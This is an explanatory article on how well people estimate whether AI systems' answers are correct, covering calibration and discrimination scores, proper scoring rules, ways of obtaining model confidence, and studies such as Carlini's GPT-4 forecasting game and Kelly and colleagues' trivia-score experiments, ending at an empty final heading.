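# How Well People Judge Whether an AI System's Answer Is Correct

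## What is being judged and how the judgement is scored

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Users often cannot tell which, since people tend to ask about things they do not know. They can still estimate how likely an answer is to be right, which helps them decide whether to accept it, look it up elsewhere or ignore it. Researchers measure how good these estimates are by collecting them as probabilities and comparing them with how often the answers are correct. Before chatbots existed, meteorologists used the same methods to grade forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", and psychologists who study metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) used them to grade people's confidence in their own answers.

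### One question, several judgements

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, was correct. Participants read multiple-choice questions along with the model's explanations of its answers. For example, the model was asked what two carts have in common immediately after a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. It correctly chose velocity and explained that two objects that stick together move at a common velocity. Participants could not see any of the model's internal numbers, and they picked their own answer only after giving the probability.

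The probability they gave is an answer rating, which is an estimate of how likely an AI system's answer is to be correct, made after reading the answer but without knowing the right one. A forecast is made before the answer is seen. For example, someone might know only that GPT-3.5 is about to be given the cart question, and say there is a 70% chance it will get it right. The forecaster has the question and a general idea of what the system can do, while the rater also has the answer, which may contain a visible mistake or may just sound competent. Some studies ask for a forecast over a whole batch of questions, as a predicted score.

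Neither of these is the person's confidence in their own answer, although that confidence and their rating of the model's answer can constrain each other. If a reader is 70% sure that the carts share the same linear momentum, then velocity, GPT-3.5's answer, can have a probability of at most 30%, and the reader should rate it at 0.3 or below. A reader who knows no mechanics and picks blindly among four options would give their own choice a 25% chance, but may still rate the model's answer at 0.9 because the explanation persuaded them.

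General trust in AI is an attitude toward many systems and tasks, and no single answer can prove it right or wrong. The scores below cannot grade it because they require a probability that a particular answer is correct.

Steyvers and colleagues call the answer rating "human confidence" and compare it with "model confidence", the probability that the model assigns to its answer. To illustrate how much the two can differ, they describe a multiple-choice question on which the model chooses a wrong option and assigns it a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads the model's explanation assigns that option 0.95.

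### Calibration

This invented example applies to all the scores. An AI system gives ten answers, six of which are correct. A person rates eight of the ten at 0.9, and five of those eight are correct. The person rates the other two at 0.5, and one of them is correct.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About nine in ten of the answers that the person rated at 0.9 should have been right, but only 5 of 8 (62.5%) were, so the person was overconfident by 27.5 percentage points. On the answers rated at 0.5, the person was exactly calibrated. Calibration can only be assessed over many ratings, since a single wrong answer rated at 0.9 may be the one in ten expected to be wrong.

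The usual way to see calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct answers against the stated confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and with confidence on the horizontal axis overconfidence falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It sorts the ratings into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each, and averages those distances with larger groups counting for more:

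ECE = Σ (n / N) × |c − a|

The sum runs over the bins, where n is the number of ratings in a bin, N is the total number of ratings, c is the average confidence in the bin, and a is the share of the bin's answers that were correct. For the ten answers, this gives (8/10) × |0.9 − 0.625| + (2/10) × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.22. The best possible value is zero.

The ECE formula leaves some choices open, and studies make them differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which used ECE as its main measure for neural-network classifiers, and Steyvers and colleagues used bins of equal width. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of models' self-knowledge from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, which avoids nearly empty bins. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask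 for Calibration*, describe a version that squares the distances. ECE values are therefore safer to compare within a study than across studies.

ECE also drops the sign of each error, so readers cannot tell from it whether people were too confident or too cautious. Errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel out, which is one way ECE can come out too low. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that ECE can understate the true error, but say they care more about the difference between two ECE values than about either value. That defence is fair as long as ECE understates both errors by about the same amount, which is not guaranteed when people and models spread their probabilities differently over the scale. Each participant rated only 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so Steyvers and colleagues computed ECE for whole groups of participants.

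### Discrimination

A second person looks at the same ten answers and gives each a 0.6 chance of being correct. Six of the ten are correct, so the ECE is zero. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and always reports 50% confidence also has a perfect ECE. But if someone had time to check only three of the ten answers, the second person's identical ratings wouldn't help them choose which three.

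What the second person lacks is discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones whatever the average level of the ratings. The most common measure of it is the AUC, short for area under the (receiver operating characteristic) curve. One can compute it without drawing any curve. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and count how often the correct answer has the higher rating:

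AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

In the example there are 6 correct and 4 incorrect answers, which makes 24 pairs. The first person rated five correct answers at 0.9 and one incorrect answer at 0.5, so the correct answer has the higher rating in 5 pairs. The ratings tie in 16 pairs, 15 at 0.9 and one at 0.5. In the remaining 3 pairs, the incorrect answer has the higher rating. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (5 + 8) / 24 = 0.54, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The person who always says 0.6 ties on all 24 pairs and gets exactly 0.5.

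How ties are scored matters because people who give probabilities often reuse a few round numbers. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives credit for a pair only when the correct answer's rating is strictly higher. Applied literally, it would score the first person at 0.21 and the second at 0, although the same paper describes 0.5 as the chance level. Counting each tie as half makes 0.5 the chance level.

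*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, not their level. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme case of someone who reports 100% for every correct answer and 99% for every incorrect one. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the ECE for the ten answers would be about 0.40, and few readers who saw "99%" beside a wrong answer would stop to check it.

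The same paper warns against reading too much into a difference in AUC between two systems that rate their own answers. A system that is better at the task has more information to draw on when it rates itself, so its AUC may be higher for that reason alone. Servajean and Servajean, who tested GPT-5 and two other models, recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′. It expresses the ratings as the level of task skill that an ideal observer would need to produce them, and dividing it by the actual skill shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect. The measure is designed for tasks with two possible responses, and researchers have recently questioned whether it is independent of task performance. It does not transfer easily to a person who rates an AI system, because the system answers and the person rates. A simpler version of the warning still applies there, since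 a set that mixes trivially easy questions with nearly impossible ones will make almost any rater look discerning.

The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues is a different quantity. It is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the retained answers against the share of answers retained, keeping the most confident ones first. A score of 0.5 on this measure does not mean guessing.

### Scores that reward honest reporting

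ECE and AUC each capture one quality and miss the other. Two older scores respond to both. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = average of (q − y)²

Log loss, also called the logarithmic score, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what turned out to be the case:

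Log loss = average of −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss. The first person's five correct answers at 0.9 each add 0.01 to the Brier total, the three incorrect ones at 0.9 add 0.81 each, and the two at 0.5 add 0.25 each. The total is 2.98, which averages to a Brier score of 0.298 over ten answers. The log loss is 0.88, and more than three quarters of it comes from the three incorrect answers at 0.9. The person who always says 0.6 does better on both, with a Brier score of 0.24 and a log loss of 0.67. Someone who always says 0.5 would also have a better Brier score than the first person, at 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as the chance level.

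| Ratings of the ten answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for eight (five correct), 0.5 for two (one correct) | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.298 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 for the six correct, 0.99 for the four incorrect | 0.40 | 1 | 0.392 | 1.84 |

Replacing each of the first person's ratings with the true share of correct answers in its group, 0.625 for the eight and 0.5 for the two, lowers the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.2375. Overconfidence therefore added about 0.06 to the score. The recalculated score is only 0.0025 better than the constant rater's 0.24, and that difference is all the person gained by sorting the answers into a confident group and a doubtful one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that perfect calibration does not bring the score to zero. The constant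 rater is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.24, because a score of zero requires a rating of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one.

The Brier score has a further property that matters when experimenters pay for accuracy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Suppose a person believes that an answer is correct with probability p but reports q. With probability p the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is incorrect and the penalty is q². The penalty that the person expects is therefore

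p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report. Since (q − p)² is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, reporting a probability higher or lower than one's belief makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.33 if they report 0.9.

Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only the honest report gives the best expected result. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in their standard treatment, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, that both the Brier score and the logarithmic score qualify. Plausible alternatives can fail, and the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) use the plain distance |q − y| as an example. Under that rule, a person who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so but only 0.40 for claiming certainty, so they can improve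 their expected score by exaggerating. ECE is not proper either, as Lin and colleagues note of their own binned version. A rater who could tell some good answers from bad ones, and who knew that the system gets about 60% right, could ignore the differences between answers, say 0.6 every time and get a perfect score. Incentives can distort reports in ordinary life too. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that apparent over- or underconfidence may be the best policy for someone when some mistakes have worse consequences than others.

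The two proper scores differ most for extreme ratings. A rating of 1 on an incorrect answer gets a Brier score of 1, the maximum, but an infinite log loss, which makes the average log loss infinite no matter how good the other ratings were. People do sometimes answer "100%", so a researcher who wants to use log loss on human ratings has to cap them first, and the cap then affects the result.

Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of cases, so comparing studies requires care. If a system is right 90% of the time, a rater who says 0.9 to everything gets a Brier score of 0.09, far below the 0.24 of our rater who always says 0.6, but has no more insight. Meteorologists handle this with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast. With the constant 0.6 as the reference, the first person's skill is 1 − 0.298/0.24,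 or about −0.24, which is worse than the reference. This comparison is harsh because the reference uses the system's true accuracy, which the rater did not know. Skill scores of this kind are also generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Gneiting and Raftery write the Brier score as a reward, with the sign reversed, and sum it over both outcomes, so the first person's 0.298 would be −0.596 in their form.

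### Where a model's confidence comes from

A person states a probability when asked. For a model there are at least three ways to get one, and they need not agree.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, the small unit of text that it produces at each step. Suppose that after the cart question the model puts 0.60 on "A", 0.10 on "B", 0.05 each on "C" and "D", and the remaining 0.20 on everything else it might write. Dividing the figure for the chosen option by the total for the listed options gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, set out this normalised probability as

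confidence = P(chosen answer | question) / Σ P(each candidate answer | question)

Steyvers and colleagues measured how heavily GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 weighted one answer option relative to the others. With four options, the top option's score can't fall below 0.25, whereas a human rater can give a score as low as zero.

The method works less well when the answer is a phrase rather than a letter, because the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. Jiang and colleagues show a question about a character who has practised for months for a driving exam. The model assigned the correct description, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they reworded it as "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94.

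For open questions, researchers use a two-step check. The model first answers the question. A new prompt then presents the question with that answer as a proposed answer, and the model chooses whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "true", which Kadavath and colleagues named P(True). The wording of the original answer matters less here because the model classifies a claim rather than reproducing a particular string of words. Steyvers and colleagues used a version of this method for trivia questions with GPT-4o mini, and rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to one.

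The third method is to have the model write down its confidence. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow an arithmetic answer with a figure such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". Tian and colleagues prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 without training them. In some versions the model gave its answer and a probability in one reply, and in others it answered first and rated the answer afterwards. It could also list several guesses with a probability for each, and the most probable guess counted as its answer. The researchers converted phrases such as "almost certain" into numbers using a survey of 123 people. Collecting a stated percentage requires no access to the model's internals, so it is possible even with the many commercial systems that do not reveal token probabilities. For such systems, Tian and colleagues approximated the token-based figures by asking the same question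 ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up.

Steyvers and Peters call the token-based methods implicit and the stated ones explicit. Either kind can track accuracy more closely, depending on the model and the measure, so a claim about "model confidence" means little unless the method is known. The method also affects two comparisons that Steyvers and colleagues introduced. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between human and model confidence, and the discrimination gap is the difference in discrimination. If the model behind the ten answers had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.75, the first person would have a calibration gap of 0.12 and a discrimination gap of 0.21. Measuring the model's confidence differently could change both gaps even if the person's confidence stayed the same.

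Like human ratings, P(True) refers to an answer that already exists. A fair comparison for a human forecast would be an estimate the model makes before it answers, and Kadavath and colleagues built one called P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each training question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the target was two thirds. The forecast is therefore of a frequency rather than a single outcome. If a system answers the cart question correctly on two tries out of three, a person who says "67%" has forecast it perfectly, even if the one answer they then see is wrong.

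## Forecasting a model's success one question at a time

Years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers tested how well people could forecast an AI system's success before seeing its answer. The system answered questions about pictures.

### Predicting when an image model will fail

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a model they nicknamed Vicki, which took a photograph and a question such as "What color is the umbrella?" and picked one of 1,000 possible answers. Vicki got 62.2% right on the standard test for this task, which was still competitive at the time, while people score 83.3%. Many of its mistakes followed a pattern. It often answered "2" when asked how many of something there were, and it might give the dominant colour of the whole picture when asked about a small object's colour.

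The researchers recruited 88 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them little except that an AI had learned to answer questions about images. The participants looked at 1,000 pairs in all, each with an image and a question, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They didn't see its answer, because they could have checked it by looking at the image. Unlike most users of an AI system, they could usually work out the right answer themselves, but they knew little about the model.

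Participants were right 59.88% of the time, while predicting success for every pair would have been right 61.52% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives the model's successes and failures equal weight. On this measure participants scored 54.24%, slightly above the 50% expected from chance or from always predicting success. They expected a correct answer on 75.46% of the pairs, about 14 percentage points more often than the model gave one. These figures imply that they predicted success for about 79% of the questions the model got right and about 70% of those it got wrong. For yes/no forecasts, balanced accuracy equals the AUC with ties counted as half, so their AUC was 0.54.

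Practice with feedback made people's forecasts more accurate. In a second experiment, each participant worked on a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", with 100 different images. During the first 50, some participants learned after each forecast whether the model had been right, and saw their running score. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. Participants who had received no feedback were right 62.66% of the time, slightly more than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. Those who had received feedback scored 13.09 percentage points higher, at about 76%.

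Participants may have made some of that gain without learning which pictures were hard. Someone who noticed that the model usually fails at telling the time could predict failure for every picture. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare the forecasts with only one fixed rule, always predicting success, so their figures don't rule this out. A companion task suggests that people learned more than that. Participants had to guess the model's exact answer out of the 1,000, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. Giving the model's most popular answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, so they must have learned something about how its answers changed from picture to picture. Training people on groups of pictures to which the model had given the same answer worked less well. They guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time during training, but afterwards guessed the model's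 answer to single pictures only 41.6% of the time.

The groups were tiny, though, and the paper is inconsistent about their size. It describes two people per question in each condition, which would make 14 forecasters with feedback and 14 without, but its total of 28 people across both tasks is only enough for half that many. A later version of the work, by Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, counts 280 participants over all its conditions and reports the same figures for feedback. Both versions also mention two experts who took a shorter test without feedback. A researcher who worked on this kind of model scored 80%, and one from another part of computer vision scored 60%. The difference fits the idea that familiarity matters, but two people are too few to establish it.

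Showing participants some of the model's internal workings, in addition to feedback, did not significantly improve their forecasts. The researchers tried a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five likeliest answers (without naming the answers) and two kinds of heat map marking the parts of the image that influenced it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the same in 2018 for people who had no feedback. The bar chart didn't help because it contained little information about whether the model was right. A simple cutoff on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted success with only 60% accuracy. A small neural network that used all 1,000 of the model's output probabilities reached 81%, but participants never saw the full set.

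Later work on image models found similar results. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people who earned a bonus for accuracy were right 57.18% of the time without heat maps and 56.87% with them. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) suggests a possible reason. When the model was right, people who found an explanation helpful tended to improve their predictions, but when the model was wrong, higher helpfulness ratings went with worse predictions.

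### Carlini's game

A yes/no forecast doesn't reveal how sure the person is. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a public web game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, players instead enter a probability from 0 to 1 that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, will solve each of 28 tasks. The easiest is to name the capital of France, and the others include a chess position, a Wordle puzzle and a drawing of the US flag. The game scores players by log loss, under which a forecast of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whether or not GPT-4 solves the task.

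The game covers only GPT-4 as it was at launch. Carlini warns that he made it in August 2023 and that current models probably behave very differently, so experience with newer models may well mislead anyone who plays it now.

By July 2026, the average loss of other players, which Carlini lists task by task on the results page, was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions were the capital of France (0.12) and a problem in integration by parts (0.56). The mean of the 28 averages was 1.40, and the figures had hardly changed since March. At first sight, they reflect badly on the players, who as a group would have scored better by leaving every forecast at the default of 50%.

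Two of the tasks involve tic-tac-toe. The blog post *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the writer Ethan Mollick uses them to illustrate how hard it is to guess where a model will be strong or weak. One task asks for the best next move for O in a given game. The other asks for a complete web page on which a person can play against a computer that never makes a mistake. Players' forecasts were much worse for the single move, with an average loss of 2.22, than for the web page, with an average loss of 0.83.

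### How a few extreme forecasts move the average

The game has to cap extreme forecasts to keep log loss finite. The largest loss on the results page is 6.908, which is −ln 0.001, so the game apparently treats a forecast of 0 as 0.001 and a forecast of 1 as 0.999. A forecast that is certain and wrong therefore adds about as much loss as ten forecasts of 50%.

Suppose a fifth of players are certain and wrong about a task, and everyone else says 50%. Their average log loss is 0.2 × 6.908 + 0.8 × 0.693 = 1.94, well above the game's actual mean, even though four in five players matched the 50% rule. Under the Brier score, the same group would average 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the rule. The certain fifth would account for half of the total Brier score and 71% of the total log loss.

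Very different groups of players can thus have the same average log loss. The table gives two examples that would fit some of the game's figures. In the first, every player makes the same forecast. In the second, some players have the maximum loss of 6.908 and the rest forecast 50%.

| Task | Average loss | If all forecasts were the same: probability given to what happened | If the rest said 50%: share of players certain and wrong |
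|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe web page | 0.83 | 43% | 2% |
| Chess move | 1.39 | 25% | 11% |
| Tic-tac-toe move | 2.22 | 11% | 25% |
| "ASCII hello" (highest loss) | 2.39 | 9% | 27% |
| Mean of all 28 tasks | 1.40 | 25% | 11% |

The mean of 1.40 could come from about one player in nine being certain and wrong on each task. The count of 26 out of 28 is no more robust. If nine players in ten gave 70% to what happened and the tenth was certain of the opposite, the average would be 1.01, which is worse than the 0.69 for answering 50%, even though almost everyone did better than that. The share of players who score worse than 0.69 overall would be more informative, because it counts a loss of 6.9 the same as a loss of 0.8. The game shows players that share when they finish, but it can't be calculated from the averages.

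None of this makes the overconfidence disappear, since being certain and wrong is overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster who says q expects a loss of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is never more than 0.69 and is only 0.33 for forecasts of 90%. An average of 1.40 means that the forecasts were too extreme for these 28 tasks. Whether most players were somewhat too sure or a minority was wildly so remains open.

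Two players' results illustrate both. One player, whose scores appear beside the July averages, had a mean loss of 1.23. Thirteen of this player's forecasts were at the cap. Ten were right, and the three wrong ones made up 60% of the total loss. If the player had said 77% on all thirteen, matching the share that were right, the mean loss would have been 0.74. Another player, on Carlini's results page from March 2026, never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance but still had a mean loss of 0.85. This player's confidence in the outcome they considered likelier averaged 74%, but that outcome occurred on only 14 of the 28 tasks. Two players are too few to generalize from, but the second result shows that a person can do worse than the 50% rule without making any extreme forecasts.

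The first player favoured the correct outcome on only 15 of the 28 tasks, hardly more than the second. That may have as much to do with the tasks as with the players. Carlini chose the tasks, and he invites readers to send in more that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". If he chose the original 28 for the same quality, sensible expectations would fail on them more often than usual. Someone who always gives 80% to the outcome they favour, and is right on 80% of everyday tasks, is perfectly calibrated on those tasks and has an average loss of 0.50. On a set of tasks where their expectations fail half the time, the same forecasts would give an average loss of 0.92, and the person would look badly overconfident. More players wouldn't fix this, because all of them face the same 28 outcomes.

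The players also chose to seek out the game and test themselves, so they may know more about language models than the general public, or they may just have stronger opinions. I think the game is decent evidence that confident claims about GPT-4 were often wrong on tasks like these, but weak evidence of how much a typical user overestimated it.

### Later games and studies

There is no obvious successor with a newer model and published scores. AI Digest's *AI Can or Can't* (2024) is a quiz about what language models can do, but it doesn't list players' results, and its makers say that capabilities have advanced rapidly since they wrote it. Research has moved on to richer versions of the task, such as *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), in which people saw how a model answered one question and then predicted whether it would get another right. Researchers have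 also had models forecast their own success, and in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) every model tested was overconfident about its success on a set of 1,140 programming tasks.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini posed about 30 questions about AI in the coming years. Half asked for a probability, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. The ranges showed that people were overconfident even before any outcome was known. Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that people's ranges for how an AI system would rank in a programming contest were so narrow and conflicting that at most half of them can be right, whatever the result. He reports the same overconfidence across all the questions.

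That argument doesn't depend on how any task turned out, so it avoids one weakness of the GPT-4 game. But the respondents were still volunteers from among his readers. Someone can also be far too sure about where AI will be in 2027 yet have a fair idea of whether today's model can solve a crossword clue.

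## Predicting an AI's score on trivia

Carlini's players forecast only GPT-4's results, so we can't tell from their errors whether people overestimate AI in particular or anyone who takes a difficult test. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked some people in January 2023 to estimate an AI system's quiz scores and others to estimate the scores of a person who had done about as well.

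### The quiz and the counterparts

The participants were 203 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets on each of art history, video games, cities and maths. One question asked which Middle Eastern country has Damascus as its capital, and another asked for x in 4(3x + 3) − (x + 5) = 106.

After each set, participants estimated how many of the 12 questions they had got right and how many their counterpart had. For about half of them, the counterpart was an "AI system". For the rest, it was a real person from an earlier trial run, given an invented name such as Caitlin. Participants never saw the counterpart's answers, so they were predicting a score. Unlike most people who consult a chatbot, they had just tried the questions themselves. They earned $7, plus up to $2 for accurate estimates of the counterpart's scores. Two thirds of them saw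 both true scores after each set, and the others got no feedback.

The human counterparts were the five best and the five worst of 34 people in the trial run. To find AI counterparts of equal accuracy, the researchers tried three sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and three set-ups of GPT-3 that differed in version and prompt. They chose a close match for each topic.

| Topic | Accurate people | Accurate AI | Inaccurate people | Inaccurate AI |
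|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art history | 75.4% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Video games | 73.8% | 72.9% | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Cities | 71.3% | 70.8% | 33.8% | 31.3% |
| Maths | 90.0% | 89.6% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

Averaged over the topics, the accurate counterparts of both kinds got about 78% of the questions right and the inaccurate ones about 44%. But each "AI system" was a composite. The accurate one used UnifiedQA for cities and a different GPT-3 set-up for each of the other three topics.

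### Estimates without and with feedback

On average, the 67 participants without feedback put the AI's score 3.0 points out of 12 above their own, and another person's score 0.8 points above. They had only a description of the counterpart, so the difference of 2.2 points reflects what they believed about AI systems and people in general. Neither figure is an error in itself, because they were not judging any particular AI or person.

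The 136 participants who saw the true scores moved their estimates towards those scores quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions), then more slowly. Their estimates had still not reached the true scores by the end. They still estimated the accurate AI's score at about 0.6 points above that of equally accurate people, and the inaccurate AI's at about 0.2 points above that of equally inaccurate people.

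These remaining gaps are much smaller than the 2.2 points without feedback. Each comes from comparing groups of about 34 participants, and Kelly and colleagues report no significance test for either, so the gap of 0.2 in particular may be due to chance. The evidence that people start with a strong expectation in favour of AI is much firmer than the evidence that this expectation persists after 16 rounds of feedback.

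### Item response theory

An estimated score mixes two beliefs, one about how good the AI is and one about how hard the questions are for it. To separate them, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. A pupil who gets 6 out of 12 on a hard test may know more than one who gets 9 out of 12 on an easy test, so raw scores from different tests are not comparable. Item response theory deals with this by placing each test-taker's ability, a, and each question's difficulty, d, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

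P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they take the results of many test-takers on the same questions and look for the values that would make those results likely. Adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so they also have to fix a zero point, usually by assuming that abilities average zero.

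Kelly and colleagues treated each set of 12 questions as a single item. They divided the probability range from 0 to 100% into 13 equal bands, one for each score from 0 to 12, and allowed for random noise. Without the noise, a probability of 73% gives a score of 9, and 50% gives a score of 6.

To apply this to beliefs, they replaced the AI's actual score with each participant's estimate of it. The ability is then the one the participant attributes to the AI, and the difficulty is how hard participants think the set was for the AI. Someone who attributes an ability of 1 to the AI would estimate 9 correct answers on a set of difficulty 0 and 6 on a set of difficulty 1. Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, three of the four researchers, had developed the approach for people's judgements of themselves and each other in *Differentiating mental models of self and others* (2023).

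Researchers also apply item response theory to AI systems' own answers. Gor, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Do great minds think alike?*, which compares how well people and AI systems answer quiz questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. This is less of a concern for Kelly and colleagues' main analysis, which uses estimates made by people.

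### One ability or four

Kelly and colleagues tested whether people think of an AI as good or bad at trivia overall, or judge its ability separately for topics such as maths and art. They fitted two versions of the model to the estimates. In one, each participant attributes a single ability to the counterpart, and in the other, each attributes four, one per topic.

The comparison is less direct than it seems because each question set is assumed to be equally difficult for all participants. If everyone expects the AI to do better at maths than at art, the one-ability version can account for this by treating the maths sets as easier. It fits poorly only when participants disagree about where the AI is strong. Some of that disagreement was justified, since the accurate AI beat the inaccurate one by 48 percentage points on art but by only 21 on video games.

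The researchers compared the versions by holding back each participant's last four estimates and measuring how much probability each version gave to them. For estimates of the AI, the version with one ability typically gave 16% and the version with four gave 18%. Spreading the probability evenly over the 13 possible scores would give 8%. The figures for human counterparts were almost the same. The improvement from four abilities is modest, but that version also did better on two other standard criteria, which indicates that participants formed some idea of their counterpart's strengths and weaknesses.

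The four-ability version also estimates how strongly the attributed abilities correlate across participants. A high correlation between art and cities means that participants who think more highly of the AI's ability in art also tend to think more highly of its ability in cities. These correlations were much higher for AI counterparts than for human ones, even though both had nearly the same accuracy in every topic. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

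Part of the difference could come from the design. Among participants who got feedback, those in the AI condition saw one of two sets of scores, while those in the human condition saw the scores of one of ten people, each with their own strong and weak topics. Ten people can differ in more ways than two AI systems can, so learning from the feedback alone might have produced lower correlations for people. Kelly and colleagues report that the true abilities were about equally correlated for both kinds of counterpart, which counts against this explanation, but with only two AI counterparts, that check uses very little data.

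In the first round, the average estimates from participants with the inaccurate AI were similar for its scores on art, video games and cities, while estimates for people varied more between topics. Participants then lowered their estimates of the AI by similar amounts in all four topics. The estimates for maths and video games should have gone up, because they were already too low. Apparently, the AI's poor results on art or cities led participants to expect less of it at maths too.

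By the last round, the estimates differed somewhat between topics but remained too close together, particularly for the AI. Participants had probably seen enough evidence to do better. Before the last maths set, each had seen the AI's scores on three other maths sets, or 36 questions. Chance alone would put the average of those three scores off by about 0.9 points, while the inaccurate AI's true averages were 4 points apart (3.5 out of 12 on art and 7.5 on maths).

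### When one task is evidence about another

People also carry beliefs about an AI between tasks that are less alike than trivia topics. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher.

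Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict for a person who believes the same system is doing all three tasks and knows little else about it, because success at one task may well be evidence about another. The same objection applies to the "general intelligence" bias. Kelly and colleagues gave their AI a human pattern of strengths by choosing different models for different topics, so their results can't show what a person should expect of a single real system.

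Measurements of real systems partly support the participants. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for a group of AI systems, and found that the systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. For most of them, language was among the strongest capabilities and action planning among the weakest. Someone who learns that one system in such a group beats another at language can reasonably expect it to be better at planning too, but not to plan as well as it writes. The eight capabilities are much broader than trivia topics, so the pattern may not hold for art and cities.

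*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how success carries over from task to task are badly wrong for AI systems, because these systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance. Kelly and colleagues' data fit a narrower version of this claim. After some feedback, people have a fair idea of how well an AI performs overall, but they underestimate how much its performance varies by topic.

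### Learning from one answer at a time

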